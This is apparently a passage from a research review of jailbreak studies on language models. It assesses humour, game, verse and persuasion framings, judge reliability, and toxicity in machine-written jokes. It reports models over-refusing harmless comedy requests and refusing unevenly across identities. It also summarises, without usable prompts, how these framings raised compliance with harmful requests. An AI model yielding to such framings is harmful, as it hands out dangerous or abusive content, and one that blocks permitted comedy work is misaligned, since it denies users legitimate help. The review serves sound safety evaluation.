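Cisneros-Velarde tested two prompts with more humour, and neither did better than the original prompt very often. The first spread a knock-knock routine over several turns before the humorous request, and the second put the joke and the request in a single message. He compared each with the original in 84 cases. The first did better in only 4, all on Llama 3.3 70B and by between one and four requests. He counts 9 improvements for the second, although his published figures show 10. He suggests that too much humour distracts the model from the request, and that a jailbreak needs a balance between the two.

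The experiment doesn't isolate the amount of humour well enough to support this conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four of the seven added texts, all scenes in which a man innocently comes across the harmful request. The researcher did not ask the model to make two of these scenes funny, so 24 of the 84 comparisons in each test did not clearly involve more humour.

These scenes allow a cleaner comparison, because each humorous scene has a counterpart that the model wrote without the instruction to be funny. Over both tests, the humorous scene did better in 28 pairs and worse in 18, with two ties, which is close to what chance would give. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model for which the humorous scenes did clearly better, winning 10 of 12 pairs. Adding a scene usually lowered success whether or not it was meant to be funny, so extra length explains the drop about as well as excessive humour does.

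The opening turns themselves also lowered the success rate. On the 100-request set, Mixtral's success rate fell to between 6% and 14% in the knock-knock version, compared with 36% for plain requests. With the same added texts in a single message, the rate was between 22% and 38%. The safest interpretation is that adding more material to this particular prompt did not make it more effective.

### A judge that was also a contestant

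Llama 3.3 70B labelled the replies and was also one of the four models tested. The humorous prompts succeeded least often against it. It may have judged its own style of writing leniently, or, as the larger of the two Meta models, it may have had better safety training. Human labels on a sample of replies would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports none.

Cisneros-Velarde sensibly told the judge to look for unsafe content even in comic replies, and to label a reply unsafe only if it contained both harmful content and specific details. A reply that cheerfully promised to help but gave no harmful details counted as safe.

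The single-verdict judging method from JailbreakBench, which Cisneros-Velarde adapted, is error-prone. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels and found this one among the weakest. In a sample of 330 replies that excluded outright refusals, people agreed with only 65% of the successes it reported. Mu's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the replies that people considered failures. However, Mu used a different model as the judge, and none of the attacks in that sample relied on a joke.

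Errors of this size can't explain the result for Gemma 3 27B. If all 100 of its humorous replies had been harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged 12% of them would have reported about 12 successes, not 49. But such errors could explain the 3-point gap for Llama 3.3 70B. Plain refusals are easy to label, so if the joke only replaced them with harmless banter, the judge could wrongly flag more replies as harmful.

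Style can also make a judge miss harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote replies as stories. Three judges then missed 12 to 24 percentage points more of the unsafe replies, while a human annotator's labels hardly changed. A fourth judge instead flagged 6 percentage points more of the safe replies.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a sentence or short passage before or after each otherwise unchanged reply. Additions that affected only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising, changed 2.1% of the most affected judge model's correct verdicts and at most 0.6% for most of the others. When a harmful reply opened with a refusal and then continued as before, that same judge changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Stricter grading instructions, which told the model to ignore tone, reduced this to 1.7%.

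Some of the replies Cisneros-Velarde quotes open with mock reluctance, which resembles an opening refusal. His judge may therefore have missed some successes, as well as counting some failures as successes. The true success rate for Gemma 3 27B could be above or below 49%, but it's very unlikely to be near zero.

### Whether a comic answer is any use

The judge looked for specific details in each reply, but nobody checked whether those details were right. A reply could therefore be properly labelled "unsafe" and still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. This limitation matters for dangerous instructions but matters little for abuse.

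A humorous reply may not answer the request at all. Wu, Gao and colleagues, in *HumorReject*, trained models to refuse harmful requests by deflecting them with a joke. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, attacked this defence by exposing the models to examples of offensive humour. The toxicity of the replies rose 3.14-fold, yet 97.8% of them still passed as safe responses to the harmful request. Tone and content need separate scores, because a judge that reacts to the cruelty of such a reply would report a jailbreak even though the model had not given the information.

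Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that common scoring methods overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgment. This was partly because jailbreaks that overcame a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so a jailbroken model may answer badly.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss without handling dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

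(accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions.

They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but solves 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 50%. The tax reached 92% for methods that rewrote the request heavily and was almost zero for another method.

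None of the eight jailbreaks was humorous, so it is unknown whether putting a request inside a joke makes a model's answers less accurate. Cisneros-Velarde's prompt leaves the request intact, which should help the model answer the right question. But it also asks for comedy, and a model writing comedy may leave out a step or invent one. Putting mathematics problems inside the same humorous text would settle this easily, without producing harmful content.

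Poor answers from jailbroken models are becoming a less reliable protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's models, mainly with biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. A joke that got past a strong model's refusals might well produce a usable answer.

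### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the humour experiment on models released in 2026. Cisneros-Velarde did not test proprietary models or reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and left both for future research. He tried to notify the developers of all four models on 16 May 2025, so some of them may have trained later models against the prompt. He attributed the prompt's success to mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training had not covered humorous requests.

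Cui and colleagues studied what happens when 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turn ordinary text into comedy. They did not compare a plain harmful request with the same request inside a joke.

The best indirect evidence comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which compared four families of attack and counted a success only when at least four of five judges agreed. Static templates, the family a fixed humorous text belongs to, had the lowest success rate. One-shot persuasion ranked just above them, succeeding on 3.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Claude Fable 5. Automated searches that adapted to the model's replies had the highest rates, at 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

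This result covers static templates as a group, and a humorous template could do better or worse than the others. If it were typical, it would succeed on fewer than one in 200 attempts against Fable 5, compared with about half of all requests against Gemma 3 27B in 2025.

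## Experiments on the jokes that chatbots write

A chatbot can also write something offensive when the user has not asked for it. In one example from *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), a model received the harmless first half of a joke and finished it with a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman. This was not a jailbreak, because the user's request broke no rule.

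### Ten thousand unfinished jokes

The researchers took joke openings from r/Jokes, a forum on Reddit, and asked six open-weight models for punchlines. Each model completed each of 10,000 openings five times, producing 300,000 jokes in total. The researchers then added a persona, an instruction to imitate a famous comedian. With 50 comedians, from Bob Hope to Sarah Silverman, this produced another 15 million jokes.

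Small classifiers, each trained for a single task, labelled the jokes as stereotyped or not and as toxic or not. A judge model rated them on three-point scales. By the classifier's count, 54.9% of the ordinary jokes were stereotyped, and the personas raised this to 59.1%. The judge model found a similar level but almost no rise, from 57.8% to 58.7%. The two disagreed far more about toxicity:

| Model | Toxic by classifier, ordinary | Toxic by classifier, persona | Toxic by judge, ordinary | Toxic by judge, persona |
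|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 69.8% | 70.6% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 69.4% | 71.1% | 44.2% | 50.2% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 70.6% | 78.7% | 33.4% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 75.9% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 71.8% | 78.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.9% | 80.1% | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Average | 70.9% | 75.8% | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The rise when chatbots adopt a comedian's persona is hard to count as a failure. The comedians include Don Rickles, who was known for insulting people, so a faithful imitation of him would be insulting. Dogra and colleagues accept that some of the rise may come from the comedians' own material. The ordinary jokes are more troubling because nobody had asked for an edgy style.

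### One set of jokes, two toxicity rates

On average, the classifier flagged 70.9% of the ordinary jokes as toxic and the judge flagged 34.6%, so they disagreed about at least 36% of the jokes. They probably disagreed about more, because each may have flagged some jokes that the other passed. The classifier would have wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless jokes if the judge were always right, and the judge would have missed more than half of the toxic ones if the classifier were.

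The classifier and the judge model may be measuring different things. The classifier was trained on machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit, whereas the judge model applied its own general standard of what makes a joke toxic. Harm in jokes is also hard to label. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark in English and Arabic, separates explicitly harmful humour from implicitly harmful humour, which models still have difficulty detecting, according to Cui and colleagues. Human labels would help to show which toxicity rate is more accurate, but the only human ratings that Dogra and colleagues used were of how funny some satirical headlines were.

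The models' toxicity ranking nearly reverses when the measure changes from the classifier to the judge, whereas rankings for jailbreaks stayed fairly similar when researchers changed the judge. Mistral Small 24B is the most toxic of the six models by the classifier and the least toxic by the judge, and OLMo-2 13B is the opposite. The rank correlation between the two columns of ordinary jokes is about −0.83. The comparison covers only six models, and the classifier's rates are close together, but neither column is a reliable basis for choosing the safest model for writing jokes.

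The two measures agree more closely on the average effect of the personas, with toxicity rising by 4.9 percentage points on one and 4.7 on the other. This agreement is partly luck, because the measures differ widely on some models. For OLMo-2 32B, toxicity rose by 8.1 points according to the classifier and 2.1 according to the judge. For Mistral Small 24B, the judge's increase was 12.5 points, twice the classifier's, and this model accounts for almost half of the judge's average increase. Toxicity rose for all six models on both measures, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is not.

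### Where the openings came from

Dogra and colleagues wanted openings that were neutral in themselves but left room for a model to add a stereotype. They used the stereotype classifier to pick out stereotyped jokes from the forum, removed the punchlines, discarded any opening that the classifier still flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the rest. This is a sensible way to test whether models will add stereotypes to such openings.

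It is a poor way to estimate how often a model stereotypes people when someone just asks for a joke. Suppose that one joke opening in ten is of this kind, that models finish such openings with a stereotype 55% of the time, and that they do so with other openings 5% of the time. The overall rate would then be

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

These figures are invented, but they show how much the published rate could differ from the rate ordinary users encounter. Some models may also have been trained on the forum and reproduced the original punchline, which the classifier had already helped label as stereotyped.

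The same classifier chose the openings and scored the finished jokes, so its mistakes affect both steps. If it wrongly flagged many jokes about marriage, for example, marriage would be over-represented among the openings, and the classifier would then flag many of the new punchlines as well. The judge model's similar figure for stereotypes suggests that such mistakes don't explain the whole result. The comparison between ordinary jokes and personas also still holds, because both used the same openings.

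Cui and colleagues found much lower rates when they asked five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to continue humorous texts. Depending on the model, 3% to 10% of the continuations were at least mildly toxic and 3% to 7% were at least subtly stereotyped. They also used different source texts and a different judge model, whose labels human experts reviewed. The drop could therefore come from better models, less provocative texts or stricter labelling. The figure of more than half does not apply to machine-written jokes in general.

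### Whether offensive jokes score as funnier

Dogra and colleagues also tested whether offensive jokes score higher for humour. They trained a model to predict how many upvotes a joke would receive on r/Jokes, on a logarithmic scale, and kept the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each opening. The average score was 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype, 0.869 for those with a subtle one and 0.891 for those with a strong one, a rise of about 7%. It was 0.844 for non-toxic jokes and 0.900 for severely toxic ones.

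The 7% rise from jokes with no stereotype to jokes with a strong one is on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't mean the jokes are 7% funnier. Converted back into upvotes, the gap is about one upvote at most. The scoring model's typical error on a single joke is about 0.68 on the logarithmic scale, some twelve times the gap. A gap this small can still be real when averaged over thousands of jokes, but the effect is modest and may partly reflect the taste of one Reddit forum.

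Because each model wrote several punchlines for the same opening, the researchers argue that the stereotype itself raises the score. But their averages use only the best punchline for each opening, so the stereotyped and clean punchlines they compare come from different openings. Some subjects may attract both stereotypes and upvotes. Averaging the differences between stereotyped and clean punchlines within each opening would deal with this problem.

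The judge model's ratings show a similar pattern. It rated 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes as hilarious, compared with 68.7% of those without a stereotype. For toxicity, the figures were 83.0% for severely toxic jokes, 90.5% for mildly toxic ones and 62.1% for the rest. The rank correlations with humour are weak, at about 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity. The same model supplied both sets of ratings, so the link could come from how it rates jokes. Its humour ratings were also unusually high.

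Dogra and colleagues warn of a "bias amplification loop", in which models produce offensive jokes and automated raters reward them. A developer who trained a model to maximise these scores would reward slightly more offence. The experiment measured these scores but did not train a model on them, so it can't show how strong the loop would become.

The researchers also tested whether safety training had made stereotyped punchlines less likely. They measured surprisal, the average of −log P over the pieces of text in a punchline, where P is the probability that the model gave each piece. A higher value means a less expected punchline. In the three OLMo models, stereotyped punchlines were if anything slightly more predictable, with surprisal falling from 2.83 without a stereotype to 2.76 with a strong one. In the other three models, surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75. The researchers acknowledge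 that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of writing, so the result may have nothing to do with humour.

### Satirical headlines that people rated

Human ratings are the best check on the automated humour scores. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model turn serious headlines into satire, about 100 for each model. Ten university students rated the results, with three rating each headline. Dogra and colleagues then used a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the same headlines for stereotypes and toxicity.

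Between 14% and 18% of the satirical headlines were stereotyped, compared with about 9% of the serious ones. Across all three models, the judge found stereotypes in 25 of the 117 headlines that the students found funny (21%) and 21 of the 158 that they did not (13%). This gap of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could well be chance. The gap was largest for GPT-4, with stereotypes in 8 of 39 funny headlines (20.5%) and 5 of 55 unfunny ones (9.1%). Toxicity hardly differed, at 85% for the funny headlines and 84% for the others.

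A more basic problem with the toxicity labels is that the judge model rated about 82% of the serious headlines as toxic. These headlines came from an online game in which players edited the jokes out of headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion, and some may have been about grim subjects. Even so, a rate this high makes the judge's labels weak evidence about whether satire is toxic.

This weakness also affects the test in which Dogra and colleagues told two models to complete the jokes without being offensive. Stereotyped output fell from 60.9% to 51.6% for OLMo-2 13B and from 60.9% to 43.9% for a Mistral 8B model. Toxic output fell only slightly, from 48.2% to 46.3% for OLMo-2 and from 27.1% to 26.1% for Mistral. The researchers conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models learned, and that for many openings a model may have no likely ending that is both funny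 and non-toxic.

That may be true of some openings, but a loose measure of toxicity would produce the same result. If many of the flagged jokes were harmless to begin with, the models had nothing to remove. The fall in stereotypes shows that the instruction had some effect, but a polite request is still a weak guardrail, since about half of the jokes from these deliberately chosen openings remained stereotyped.

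### Who appears when a picture gets funnier

Roger Saumure, a PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that when he and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to make an image funnier, it might turn a white man driving a car into an obese man in oversized glasses. Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni tested this systematically in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025).

According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, two assistants who did not know the hypothesis generated images from 150 descriptions of human activities. They then asked for a funnier version of each image and repeated the process, for 600 images in all. The funnier images contained more stereotyped portrayals of people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, and showed racial and gender minorities less often.

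Saumure suggests that developers have corrected for bias against politically sensitive groups while neglecting others. The shift seemed to come mainly from the image generator, DALL-E, and less from the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it. None of the original images showed a person of high body weight, so that share could not fall. Only about 9.8% showed women, and random changes would probably have added more of them, yet the share of gender minorities fell. This fits Saumure's explanation, although the study covered only one system. A guardrail that prevents insulting jokes about a group by leaving the group out also has the drawback of making that group less visible.

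### What professional comedians found

Comedians described a similar drawback in 2023. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. They spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience. On average, they rated the chatbots 54.6 out of 100 as creative tools, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

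Several comedians had trouble getting chatbots to write sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One reported that the chatbot stopped writing anything dark, apparently because it had taken the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A different participant then asked for one from the perspective of a white man, and the chatbot wrote it. Some participants called this censorship, arguing that comedians need to try out material before deciding what is acceptable and can discard bad jokes without a filter.

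The workshop participants disliked more than the refusals. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Others blamed the chatbots' lack of personal experience or knowledge of the audience. No participant used the same model with its safety training removed, so the workshops can't show how much of the blandness came from guardrails and how much from the model being bad at jokes. Horvitz and colleagues also found that GPT-4's satire was less funny than The Onion's and that the model sometimes refused to write jokes about offensive topics.

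Mirowski and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, had expected complaints about censorship and asked the comedians about it directly, which may have encouraged such complaints. They did not measure how often the chatbots refused. The workshops are good evidence that over-refusal affected some working comedians in 2023, but the chatbots used there are long out of date.

### Who is allowed to tell the joke

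Newer work puts numbers on the unequal treatment that the comedians described. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 requests for jokes in which one kind of person makes fun of another, then swapped the two. They sent these to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4, and measured the gap in refusals:

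|R(A→B) − R(B→A)|,

where R(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, a difference of 54 refusals per 80 requests. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points. For jokes between white and Black people, the gap ranged from 16.3 points for Claude to 43.8 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 47% of requests for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20% of requests for a janitor's joke about a lawyer.

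Comedians often draw a similar line between "punching up" at the powerful and "punching down" at the weak, so some asymmetry may be reasonable. Kim and colleagues object that the models seem to react to the labels rather than the whole joke. They want models to refuse malicious jokes in either direction and allow harmless ones, even those that mention someone's identity. Their 80 requests include benign and malicious ones, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show over-refusal.

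The chatbot refused to write a monologue about Asian women for a comedian who was not attacking another group. A guardrail that reacts to such words in a request can block harmless material like hers. It can also miss a stereotype that the model adds to an innocent opening, as in the joke about the drunken Irishman. Catching that joke requires checking the finished text, and the disagreement over toxicity shows that such checks can be unreliable.

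Refusals have not stopped comedians from using chatbots. Cui and colleagues surveyed 45 stand-up performers from one comedy community for their 2026 study and found that 71.1% used language models to refine or review scripts. Of the 35 who used AI, 11 (31.4%) had encountered a safety refusal, and only two encountered refusals often. Performers who had encountered one were more likely to plan to increase their use of AI, perhaps because heavy users run into more refusals. The survey did not assess whether the refusals were justified, so some of the 11 may have submitted jokes that a chatbot was right to decline.

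## Experiments with games, verse and persuasion

In Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, the joke raised the success rate on one model from almost zero to about half. Success rates in experiments with games are much higher, often above 90%. But those attacks combine a game with several other techniques, so the figures don't show whether a game has an effect of its own or is just one of many unusual framings that work. Experiments with verse and persuasion help answer this, because most of them also tested similar requests without the framing.

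### Two attacks that use games

In *To Survive, I Must Defect*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an attack from the games of game theory, which are situations where each side's best choice depends on what the others do. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other. They tested the attack on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to five rounds of conversation per request. Another language model adapted the attack during each conversation.

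On the 520 requests of AdvBench, which Cisneros-Velarde also used, six of the models gave harmful answers to 94–100% of requests, depending on the model and the judge. Claude 3.5 did so for 72–79%. On the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, Claude's rate was 58–77%, while the other six stayed above 86%. Plain requests got harmful answers less than 3% of the time on both sets. Five tries at 3% each would succeed at least once only about 14% of the time, so extra tries can't explain the result.

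Apart from Claude, these models almost never refused outright. Among the AdvBench requests that failed under both main scoring rules, Sun and colleagues found only three outright refusals from the other six models, which had received 3,120 requests in total. Claude 3.5 refused 128 of its 520.

In *GAMBIT*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented harmful requests as part of a competition. They tested eight models that accept both pictures and text, using 750 requests that each came with an image. The attack succeeded on 85.9% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 56.6% for the best rival method, and on 92.1% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded much less often against OpenAI's o4-mini, at 31.3%, but the best rival method managed only 11.7% on that model.

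In these figures, a request counts as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 32% would produce 85.9% over five attempts, and about 15% would produce 56.6%. The real attempts were not identical, because the attack revised its prompt after a failure. The rival methods were also scored over five attempts, so comparing them is reasonable, but someone who tried the game once would succeed much less than 85.9% of the time.

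### What the game added

Both studies include an ablation that measures the effect of adding the game to the other devices. Sun and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4o mini, with 50 requests and two sets of judging instructions. Plain requests succeeded 4% of the time. Role-play without a game succeeded 60% or 54% of the time, depending on the instructions. Adding the game raised this to 84% or 80%, and adding the model that adapted the attack raised it to 100%.

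Role-play alone added at least 50 points, about twice as much as the game then added, although Sun and colleagues call the game "the main source of improvement".

Hu and colleagues ran their ablation on GPT-4o, with 150 requests in each of two categories:

| Attack | Self-harm | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised request | 40.7% | 14.7% |
| Disguise and game | 69.3% | 37.3% |
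| Disguise, game and repeated revision | 88.0% | 64.7% |

They conclude that the game contributed more than any other single step, but their own figures show that another step added more in both categories, the disguise for self-harm and the repeated revision for animals.

Still, the game added between 23 and 29 percentage points in each of these comparisons, roughly three to five standard errors. That is decent evidence that a game strengthens an existing attack. Neither study tested the game without the role-play or the disguise, so we don't know whether it would get past a refusal by itself.

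Neither ablation replaced the game with a serious text of the same length, although Hu and colleagues observe that changing the length of a prompt can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. The gain might therefore come from the game, the pressure to answer, or the extra text around the request.

The choice of game made little difference. On GPT-4o mini, two other games from economics scored between 90% and 100%, and five versions of the prisoner's dilemma with new settings scored between 86% and 100%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one text that happened to work, which is an advantage over the humour experiment. But it's doubtful that a prisoner deciding whether to betray someone counts as playful. These experiments test competition and incentives more than light-heartedness, and the games don't resemble the guessing game that produced the Windows keys.

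### Attacks without a game

Sun and colleagues compared their game attack with 12 others on the same requests. One of these, which disguises the wording of a request in a single message and involves no game, did about as well on Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. On Claude 3.5 it succeeded on 69.6% of the AdvBench requests, against 72.5% for the game, a gap of 15 requests out of 520, or about one standard error. Under a different judge, the gap was 9 points. But on GPT-4o mini the game did far better, at 97.5% against 40%.

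The full attack had an advantage because a model adapted it, so a fairer comparison uses the version with only role-play and a game. That version scored 84% or 80% on the 50 requests, depending on which of two sets of judging instructions was used. On the same model and requests, a method that places the request inside an ordinary task scored 82% or 58%, and a method based on persuasion scored 60% or 28%. The game beat the ordinary task by one request under the first set of instructions and by 11 under the second.

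Some unusual framings fail. A widely shared role-play prompt from the early days of ChatGPT had no success against GPT-4o on AdvBench. Hu and colleagues tried the same prompt and two similar ones, and none succeeded on more than 19% of requests. Developers have probably trained their models to recognise these prompts, so an unusual framing may also need to be unfamiliar to work.

A game is probably one of several framings that can help an attack, and its advantage over the others probably depends on the model and on who scores the replies. A general claim that games are especially good at defeating guardrails would need much better evidence.

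### How much the judge matters here

Hu and colleagues used only one judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Sun and colleagues used it alongside two GPT-4o judges and found that it sometimes labelled meaningless strings as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 put the success rate of one attack on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at 100%, while both GPT-4o judges put it at zero. Sun and colleagues therefore treated Llama Guard 3's figures as an upper bound, and the 85.9% is probably best treated the same way.

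In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scoring methods to the same replies. On 1,040 replies to one attack, Llama Guard missed only three of the 48 successes that a human annotator found. But it also flagged 20 replies that the annotator didn't count as successes, so almost a third of its reported successes were doubtful. The annotator was one of the researchers, and another person might have judged some replies differently.

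Under all eight judging methods, a second attack was at least 58 points more effective than the first. Smaller differences depended on the method. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one method and less vulnerable under another, while the human labels showed little difference. The 29-point lead that Hu and colleagues report over the best rival on GPT-4o falls between these cases, so it's probably real, but its size could change a lot with another judge.

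Researchers often adopt their tool's definition of success. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers, a much wider range than either game study covered. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a dangerous request, and sent every poem to every model once. On average, 62% of the replies counted as unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

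The 62% is hard to interpret, because the paper reports no results for the same 20 requests in prose. The researchers also call the poems the "top 20" in one table, so they may have picked them from a larger set. Twenty poems also can't establish much about any one model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. GPT-5 nano, for example, passed all 20, but it would still have about a 5% chance of doing that if it failed on 14% of such poems.

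The better evidence comes from 1,200 standard test requests. DeepSeek-R1 turned each one into verse, and the researchers sent both versions to all 25 models, again with one try each. The average success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, with large differences between developers:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
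| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Verse made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to give unsafe replies, although the paper's title calls verse a universal jailbreak. The model replied unsafely to 2.3% of the requests in prose (about 27) and 0.6% in verse (about 7). A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, so verse can evidently make a model more cautious as well as less.

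The rise was similar for offensive and dangerous requests, at 34 points for hate and 38 for weapons capable of mass harm. This somewhat supports Gaumond and Wittes' view that hateful stories are a stand-in for dangerous output. But the rates are averages over all 25 models, so they can't show whether the same models fail on both.

The scoring rule was loose because a reply could count as unsafe just for going along with a harmful request, whereas Cisneros-Velarde also required specific details. The three judge models were among the 25 under test, and one of them had written the poems. People labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies, and the researchers report strong agreement between these labels and the judges' verdicts. The same scoring rule applied to replies to the prose prompts, so it can't easily explain an average gap of 35 points. But some of the gap may come from replies that played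 along with a poem without giving any useful information.

The study also can't show which feature of verse makes it work. The poems used metaphor and imagery as well as rhythm, and a metaphor can hide what a request is about, so verse may work partly as a disguise, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) treats verse as one of many styles that differ from the plain instructions guardrails handle best.

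This view fits tests by MLCommons, the organisation behind the standard requests, in which more conventional jailbreaks raised the rate from 20.1% to 39.9%. The two sets of figures came from different judges, so they don't show whether verse is more effective than those jailbreaks, but verse is clearly not the only technique with a large effect.

### Persuasion

The most carefully controlled experiments tested persuasion rather than jokes, games or poems. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tested seven principles that psychologists use to explain how people persuade each other: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't.

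They made two requests of GPT-4o mini. One asked it to insult the user, and the other asked how to make a regulated anaesthetic. With 1,000 conversations for each combination, the total was

2 requests × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 1,000 = 28,000 conversations.

The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used persuasion. The insult request is a weak test of a guardrail, because the only person insulted is the user who asked for it. But compliance rose almost as much for the drug request, from 38.5% to 76.5%.

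The seven control prompts all asked for the same drug and none was meant to persuade, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental wording can evidently affect compliance as much as any principle of persuasion. Most of the other experiments compare a framing with only one version of the plain request, so a slightly different version might have made the measured effect of a joke or a game much larger or smaller.

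The average gain from persuasion fell from 39 points to 28 when the tests covered more insults and more drugs. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped only about half the time, partly because some requests already succeeded almost every time and others almost never did.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances, again with matched controls. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every persuasion principle raised average compliance on every model, and 19 of the 21 gains were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the user gets agreement to a smaller request before making the real one, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47%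 to 83%. Liking, which relies on praise, raised it only from 19% to 26%. Liking is the principle closest to a friendly joke, so friendliness alone may not explain much of the humour result.

The 16-point gain is probably higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to, which left room for persuasion to work. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that newer models often detected obvious persuasion and compliance then fell sharply, so the researchers had to write subtler prompts. Dolan also says the compliance figures include partial answers, which left out details such as quantities or temperatures.

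Persuasion may work less well when the answer would be useful to someone planning harm. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a technique in which the user makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. The technique raised Claude Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 points on requests that asked only for a verdict and gave the user nothing to misuse. It did not raise any model's compliance with requests for usable harmful content.

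### Which results can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues liken bad comparisons of attack success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The table below gives the main results, with one row for the joke, and contains several mismatches of this kind. The developers of all the models in the table have since released newer ones.

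| Framing | Models | Without it | With it | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke (Cisneros-Velarde) | Gemma 3 27B | 2.2% | 54.3% | One try |
| Full game attack (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0% | 99.6% | Up to five rounds |
| Full game attack (Sun and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 | 0% | 72.5% | Up to five rounds |
| Game added to role-play (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 60% | 84% | Top score from a judge model |
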